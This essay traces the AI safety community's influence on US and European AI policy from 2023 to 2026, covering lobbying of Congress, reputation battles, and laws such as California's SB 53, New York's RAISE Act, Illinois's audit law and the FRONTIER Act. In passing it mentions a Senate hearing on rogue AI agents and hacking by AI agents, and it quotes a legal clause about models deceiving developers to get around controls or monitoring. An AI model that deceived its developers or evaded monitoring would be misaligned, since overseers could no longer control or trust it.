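In May and June 2023, one AI safety advocate held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff and later published an account of them. Congress had no settled opinions on AI, and many of the aides seemed to want to learn. Many asked for draft legislation, which the advocate didn't have. The advocate usually mentioned loss of control as one of several threats. By the advocate's own estimate, the meetings mainly led staff to think about AI more and make it a higher priority in their offices.

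Someone who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 was less impressed, pointing out that an aide might have a hundred priorities, each with its own advocates, and that offices hire many aides for their skill at pretending to listen. A friendly meeting is therefore weak evidence of influence, and the advocate who had the meeting is badly placed to judge whether it influenced the office.

The advocate also asked other people who worked on AI governance about their talks with congressional staff, and the vast majority had never had any. That is hard to reconcile with the claim a few months later that the network had taken over Washington, at least with respect to Congress. The community had paid more attention to the executive branch, where RAND was about to help with Biden's order.

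The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that wanted a licensing system for advanced AI, tried to fill this gap. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 aides. Its director estimated that the average aide had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one ordinary meeting could take up all of that time. According to a former employee, offices accepted the center's edits to three draft bills. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom the center had endorsed, later questioned AI executives in language that resembled its candidate survey. The edits are decent evidence that the center influenced those drafts, but not that it influenced any law. The same employee admitted that nobody really knew how much the center had achieved.

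By the autumn of 2026, lawmakers were seeking out the community's best-known pessimists. Nate Soares told *Intelligencer*, in an interview that Zvi quotes, that members of Congress dropped in on his meeting in Washington and asked, "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" He used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, and he thought these members were asking such questions for the first time.

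Three of the five witnesses at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents around the same time came from the AI safety community: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo. One enthusiastic viewer reported that senators from both parties already knew the details of the Hugging Face hack. One senator asked whether Congress should ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

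These accounts come from people who were pleased with what they saw. Still, the change since 2023 is striking, and the community's growing reputation for political power probably contributed little to it. Soares had been making much the same argument for years, and lawmakers wanted to see him after the hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation because those events made his warnings look more plausible. The community's work did help in some cases. According to Zvi, Representative Greg Casar took the danger seriously after reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he was ready to respond when the hack happened.

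### How reporters and rivals build a reputation

A group's reputation can change even if the group doesn't, most simply through repetition. In 2023, for example, other outlets retold Politico's first article without adding any reporting.

Naming a network makes it easier to write about and makes it look more organized. Labels such as "small army" or "Doomer Industrial Complex" make a few dozen people with grants from the same foundation sound like a group with members, a purpose and perhaps a commander. The community made this easier by being small and concentrated. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that because AI safety "lives in only a few organisations", opponents can describe it, and then attack it, as one thing.

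Opponents can also tie a proposal to a donor the audience distrusts, as Leading the Future did when it linked Alex Bores's campaign to Sam Bankman-Fried. A listener who accepts the link doesn't have to consider the proposal, much as the aides in the letters experiment discounted a nonprofit's members without reading what they had written. Leicht reported in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that senior Trump officials were watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissed much of the advice they could trace to its major funders. He gave no examples, but the memo that circulated in the White House a year later fits his description.

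Each side has reasons to exaggerate the other's strength. Donors are more likely to give, and supporters to call their senators, when the opponent looks powerful. Donations to Public First Action jumped around the Bores primary, when Leading the Future looked most threatening. Accelerationists can rally donors and supporters against effective altruism in the same way. Leicht expects a tight cluster of funders like effective altruism's to be easy to raise money against.

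Groups also exaggerate their own strength, but usually to different people. A super PAC publicizes its victories so that legislators will fear it, and publicizes its rival's budget so that donors will fear the rival. A reporter who takes both kinds of statement at face value will overestimate both groups.

### Donors, subpoenas and silence

A reputation for influence can bring a group some real influence. Donors prefer groups that seem influential, and officials invite people whom others take seriously. The money and invitations then give those groups more chances to affect policy. Public First probably benefited in this way when people wrongly believed that Anthropic's millions could pay for its campaigns.

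The same reputation attracts investigators. Ted Cruz's inquiry into outside staff in federal agencies grew partly out of Politico's reporting. OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to its nonprofit critics also rested on a suspicion that someone powerful, in this case Elon Musk, was backing small organizations.

Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which use up a far larger share of a small nonprofit's resources than of OpenAI's. The subpoenas may also have affected groups that never received one. By then, many nonprofit leaders would discuss the company only anonymously, which makes it hard for their groups to build the kind of public reputation that might protect them.

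Politicians may also avoid an issue if it seems likely to make them powerful enemies. In the summer of 2026, Leicht wrote that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take positions on AI, and that some candidates refused to engage with it because of the spending in races like Bores's. By the autumn, however, many members were talking about AI, though the most vocal may not have been the ones Leicht was describing.

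### Dropping the label

The hostile attention gave people a reason to avoid the name "effective altruism". By 2023 Daniel Colson had played down his past in the movement, and Anthropic's leaders have said for years that they don't belong to it. Some of them may be describing their beliefs accurately, because a person can accept much of the movement's reasoning about AI and still dislike its views on charity, or dislike labels.

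Dropping the effective altruist label doesn't remove AI safety's ties to the movement. Transformer points out that many of the biggest names in AI safety speak at effective altruist conferences and share donors, and concludes that AI safety and effective altruism are now very hard to separate in the public mind.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the same month *Fortune* reported David Sacks's attack on its "propaganda money". The foundation may have wanted to escape its reputation, but the timing is weak evidence of that, because organizations usually plan name changes well in advance. It also had other possible motives, such as attracting donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. The new name did little to protect it from scrutiny. Less than a year later, the Stanford Review's reporters were tracing its grants to people who had called for a slowdown.

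### Does seeking power provoke resistance?

Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the community had caused much of the hostility toward it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he called it "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tended to act in ways that increased its power, whatever its motives. It raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, recruited students and preferred to hire people who shared its fears. He thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members cared strongly about effectiveness, felt that time was short and focused on elites.

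Ngo argued mainly that the world defends itself against people who seem to be gathering power. Outsiders can't check motives, and selfish people also claim to have good ones, so it is reasonable to look at who would end up in charge. He counted the conspiratorial press coverage, the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the movement for open-source AI among these defenses. He recommended work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much control over AI. He also told readers to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome. He argued that this belief leads to controlling other people, which provokes more resistance and then seems to call for more control.

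This fits the reaction to the congressional fellowships. The critics in Politico's coverage cared more about who had paid to place the fellows than about what the fellows believed. It fits the events of September 2026 less well, because the Trump administration attacked effective altruism right after AI executives had publicly called for a slowdown, and that call is enough to explain the administration's anger. Ngo also offered no measure to show that the community sought power more than groups such as environmental organizations, which also raise money and place allies in government.

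A later commenter on Ngo's essay thought the essay had become irrelevant. In this view, American politics makes almost any prominent issue partisan, so AI safety would attract enemies as soon as voters cared about it, however modestly its advocates behaved. Advocates would then have to choose between keeping the issue quiet and getting enough attention to pass laws. The senators at the rogue AI hearing didn't divide along party lines, which is weak evidence against this view, but the issue had been prominent for only a few weeks.

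### Did the community lobby too little?

Some advocates drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same years, concluding that the community had a reputation for lobbying without doing much of it. Their main example was the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

The former employee blamed the center as well as its funders, saying the center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members early over disagreements about direction. But the employee estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and that direct advocacy got about 2.5 percent of AI safety funding, or roughly $20 million of $800 million a year. These are guesses, and the employee's range for advocacy's share of funding ran from 1 to 15 percent. In 2025 Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying, according to Transformer's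 *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, though Meta lobbies on much besides AI.

Funders had reason to be cautious, because bad advocacy can lock in a poor law or turn one party against the whole subject, while bad research usually just wastes money. The employee thought that funders also favored research because more of their staff came from academia than from advocacy, and that they liked projects with quick, countable results. An organization that spends two years getting to know aides has few such results to show. Some effective altruists suspected a further bias, because Dustin Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky had ties to Anthropic and might be reluctant to pay for pressure on AI companies. They didn't accuse either man of greed, and another explanation is that the funders sincerely expected the companies to behave responsibly.

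The case for more lobbying is stronger if aides learn mainly from the groups that meet with them. Transformer argues that where Congress lacks technical knowledge, AI companies fill the gap with briefings that suit their own interests. A safety group that stays away to avoid looking power-hungry leaves those briefings to the companies. However, the shortage of money has eased since the center closed. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action in 2026 was twice the employee's estimate for the whole field's advocacy in a year.

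### A mass movement or many small ones?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht opposed another remedy, building a popular movement. He argued that movements need simple demands that last, but useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been stuck with a demand that no longer made sense. Nobody can see the risk of extinction going down, so a movement also couldn't adjust its tactics the way campaigners against road deaths can when the number of deaths doesn't fall. It would therefore probably drift toward grievances that more people share, such as jobs or the environment.

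Leicht also feared for the credibility of existing public support. Steve Bannon's viewers helped defeat the moratorium on state laws because senators believed their anger was real. If AI safety donors had organized the callers, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed them as paid. Protesters might also damage the experts' credibility. Research on other causes suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, which is difficult when both have the same funders. Leicht preferred groups that represent a narrow constituency, such as Encode, which represents young people.

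People who wanted a movement replied that the quiet approach had already failed. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress would act on AI anyway, and that the constituencies that took part would shape the result. Existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so people focused on it might need to join a coalition to get it into a law. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged at least part of the community to go to town halls, unions and churches.

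Events have given both sides some support. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Leicht had warned about this kind of association. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, over recordings in which he talked about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language.

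On the other hand, Leicht had offered Soares and Yudkowsky's book as an example of the crude messages a movement would need. A year later the book had convinced at least one member of Congress, and others were crowding into a room to question Soares. Public outreach hadn't ruined the community's access to lawmakers, which Leicht had feared it might do. But this was outreach by two authors, and most of the lawmakers' interest came from the hack, so it isn't much of a test of a mass movement. No such movement existed yet. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

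By the summer of 2026, Leicht was more worried about money. In *The Flood*, he predicted that employees of AI companies would soon become very rich when their employers went public, and that many would spend part of their wealth on politics. Only a few organizations were ready to take this money. If they received all of it, he expected the spending to provoke opposition that could cancel its effect at a fraction of the cost, as he thought had happened in the Bores race.

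Leicht also disliked having one strategy for the whole community. When Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte proposed a federal law that combined rules for frontier models with preemption of many state laws, ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht thought other legislators would learn not to propose unusual compromises. ARI could answer that it was staying loyal to the child-safety groups and unions that had helped to defeat the moratorium, and that a better deal might come later. Leicht accepted that this was a reasonable bet for one organization, but he didn't think nearly all of them should make it.

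His solution was to have more independent groups, some conservative, some friendly to technology and some populist, which would compete for the new donors and sometimes fight one another. That might make the community harder to describe as a single network, and it would give politicians in both parties groups they could work with. But if the same employees of Anthropic and OpenAI funded all of them, a hostile reporter could still trace the money to two companies, and might present the variety of groups as an attempt to hide its source.

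## How much of what it asked for did the community get?

By December 2026, the AI safety community had won several laws that make AI companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but much less power for governments to stop companies from building or releasing models. Some of its most durable gains came in 2025, when commentators were saying it had lost.

The community has never agreed on one list of demands, so any comparison of demands with results depends partly on who speaks for it. A reasonable starting point is the pause letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause, regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. In February 2024, SB 1047 added demands for published safety plans and whistleblower protection. The demand that Congress leave state laws alone came later. In June 2026,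 for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed a House draft that would have frozen many state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

| Demand | Who asked, and when | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause | Pause letter, March 2023 | No; a bill has been before Congress since September 2026 |
| Licensing | Jeff Alstott of RAND, April 2023 | No; voluntary federal reviews since June 2026 |
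| Reports to government on the largest models | Pause letter, March 2023 | Federal rule from October 2023 to January 2025; EU and state duties since |
| Public bodies to examine models | Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes, in Britain and the United States, but they can't block a release |
| Published safety plans | Sponsors of SB 1047, February 2024 | Yes in California; from 2027 in New York and 2028 in Illinois |
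| Whistleblower protection | Sponsors of SB 1047, February 2024 | Yes in California; from 2027 in Illinois |
| Liability for harm | Pause letter, March 2023 | No new right to sue; fines for breaking disclosure rules |
| Chip export controls | Jason Matheny of RAND, October 2023 | In force since 2022, loosened in December 2025, partly tightened in November 2026 |
| No federal override of state laws | ARI, June 2026 | No override law, but pressure from the White House |

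Some of these results are weaker than the table suggests. The pause letter asked for regulators, but Britain and the United States set up testing bodies that depend on companies' cooperation. Companies were also publishing safety plans before any law required them to, so the status quo was already close to what the community wanted, and a law could add only a little on the attainment scale.

The community's boldest demand, a pause on AI development, has reached Congress as a bill, but neither chamber has passed it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Casar had read Soares and Yudkowsky's book, so the community probably had some influence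 on the bill. The same survey lists two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and Congress hasn't passed those either.

### Disclosure laws in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Every three months or so, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

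The law sets no safety standard. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, says that a developer need only state "whether and how" it assesses and manages the risks. A company could therefore comply by following a weak plan. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every 75 minutes in October 2025.

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the state ended up with. According to Popular Information, that version would have required companies to ensure that their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to change it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for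 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text and brought the law much closer to California's. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Unlike California's law, New York's still lets the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, so officials could make the duties more demanding without another vote.

Illinois went further than either. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first in the country to require a yearly independent audit. SB 1047 would have required audits in California, but Scott Wiener dropped them from SB 53. Illinois legislators kept the audits but clarified who may conduct them, what they should cover and how to protect proprietary information, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois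 lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The changes answered concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency.

| | In force | Outside audit | Largest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | Yearly | $3 million |
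| Congress, FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Yearly; continuous for the biggest companies | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

Laws in three states can have effects nationwide, because a company that sells its models across the country will probably follow the same procedures everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

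### Stronger powers in Europe

The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $7 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $210 million.

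The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. This is closer to the power many safety advocates wanted than anything in the three state laws, though it isn't licensing, because developers don't need permission before releasing a model.

### The bill in Congress

The most ambitious federal bill with sponsors from both parties is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the longer draft that ARI had attacked in June. That draft borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and protected employees and contractors who reported violations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill has no whistleblower section.

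The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out duties that rise with a company's size. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and has more than $50 million in revenue, must publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. One that has spent at least $10 billion, with more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire an outside organization to judge continuously whether its safeguards are good enough. The government would license these outside organizations but not AI developers.

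The bill counts safeguards as good enough if they make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an extremely useful model might pass even if it remained quite dangerous. The bill also lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but has no provision for lowering it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

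The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing. These orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of such a risk, so the bill would also limit the government, which had used export controls against Anthropic's models that June.

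LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Trahan is already rewriting it. Her first version barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered, but on November 19 she published a summary that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

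This is much closer to what ARI wanted, and its bet on a better deal now looks more reasonable than it did in the summer. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in between, which may explain the change without any influence from ARI. Obernolte does not yet support the new version, and any bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

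### Where did Biden's reporting threshold come from?

Section 4 of Biden's October 2023 order required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry.

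RAND's written drafts for this section are the best evidence that the community influenced it. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny also told his staff shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming executive action. The claim is modest, and he had some reason to impress his employees. The drafts are unpublished. If RAND or the White House released them with their dates, anyone could check whether they contained the threshold and whether officials had written something similar beforehand.

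The number may not have come from RAND. In July 2023, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI and other organizations had published a paper that gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold a regulator might set. That weakens the case for RAND's influence but supports the case for the wider community's, since the Centre belonged to the same network. The paper also shows that company researchers were helping to develop the idea.

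The White House would probably have asked for some information about safety tests anyway, given the companies' voluntary promises that July. It is less clear that officials would have chosen a computing threshold, or a separate one for biology, without outside experts. Federal biosecurity officials might have thought of the biology threshold themselves.

The rule didn't achieve much while it lasted. No publicly known model had crossed the main threshold when Biden signed the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required regular reports, but hadn't finalized it when Trump revoked the order. The threshold of 10²⁶ lasted longer, and SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and a failed Republican bill in Utah all use it. Whoever suggested the number to the White House had more effect on state law than on the federal government.

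RAND also had an advantage over most groups because its drafts went straight to the officials writing the order. Other organizations usually submit public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the citations from 2,664 such comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, nonprofits and other civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many.

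This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence, at least through public comments. It is only weak evidence about the AI safety community, because the study groups AI safety organizations with other nonprofits. Supplying evidence also isn't the same as having influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

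### How did a vetoed bill become SB 53?

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Both bills are much better documented than Biden's order, because legislatures publish their amendments, votes and lists of supporters.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and two other scholars. In its final report in June 2025, the group recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. It also listed loss of control among the risks for which evidence was growing.

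Wiener had started the year with a small bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, which the Senate passed 37 to 0 in May. In July, after the report came out, he added the rules on safety plans and incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given him the go-ahead. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, matched the bill's main provisions to the report's recommendations. Newsom could not easily call the bill reckless, because his own experts had recommended most of it.

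Then the bill shrank. The amendments of September 5:

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm.

Anthropic wrote in support, saying the bill would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked Wiener for the changes but still opposed the bill. They wanted the law to cover risky models from small developers too, which fits badly with the theory that safety rules protect big companies. On this point they could quote Newsom's experts, who had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes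 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The community had a large part in this. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, came from it, as did roughly a third of the 48 supporting organizations. The list is an imperfect guide to who worked on the bill, since it includes the Center for AI Policy, which closed that year. More importantly, Newsom convened his experts because he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill the community had sponsored. Without that bill, he would have had much less reason to ask for a report on frontier models.

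The community probably deserves much of the credit for California having a frontier AI law in 2025, but rather little for its terms. The experts supplied the law's principles, and the amendments met many of the industry's objections. The law left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The state's labor federation and the California Democratic Party supported the law, which probably mattered more to Democratic legislators than a letter from a research nonprofit.

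### What did allies want for their own reasons?

Security hawks have the best claim to credit for the chip export controls. Matheny said in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new controls, but the US government had imposed the first broad controls a year earlier to slow China's military use of AI. Safety advocates supported the controls partly because China had weaker research guardrails, and they wanted nearly the same policy as the hawks.

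The Washington Examiner found that Senator Jim Banks was hosting a Horizon fellow when he introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office wouldn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. The case is weak evidence of influence because Banks was already a China hawk and Congress left the provision out of the final defense bill that December.

The same month, Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November the department acted against Chinese developers that rented restricted chips in other countries, and House leaders from both parties backed adding new limits to the defense bill.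 The push gained force from reports, unconnected to safety advocates, that Huang had been close to a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

State officials and child-safety groups did more than the community to prevent a federal override, because they had the votes and the public sympathy. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had written a bill on frontier models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in February, and that it died in the state Senate after passing a House committee without dissent.

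The administration could stop a state law without a federal override. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The community's demand for no federal override has formally been met, but some states have backed down without one.

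One way to separate the community's work from its allies' is to look for clauses that only the community had a reason to want. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as posted on Rep. Lori Trahan's site, counts it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. SB 53 has a nearly identical clause. Safety researchers had worried about this kind of deception for years, while unions, child-safety groups and China hawks had little reason to ask for the clause. It is hard to explain without the community's ideas, though it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

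### When did reputation and results diverge?

The community's reputation most exceeded its results in October 2023. When Politico reported that a network of advisers had taken over Washington, Congress had passed none of the laws the network supposedly wanted, and Biden had not yet signed his executive order on AI. He signed it about two weeks later, which gave the story some support, but Trump was able to cancel the order without Congress.

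In 2025, by contrast, commentators underestimated the community's influence. That July, Goldman judged that safety advocates had lost their say in AI policy. EU duties on AI developers took effect the following month, Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Commentators who focused on the White House had good reason to see a defeat, but they gave too little weight to state and EU laws, which legislatures had passed and a new president couldn't simply revoke.

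By the autumn of 2026, officials were again describing effective altruists as a powerful enemy. The community had a new law in Illinois and more sympathetic bills in Congress than ever. In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which two Democrats and a Republican chair and which has more than two dozen members. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models.
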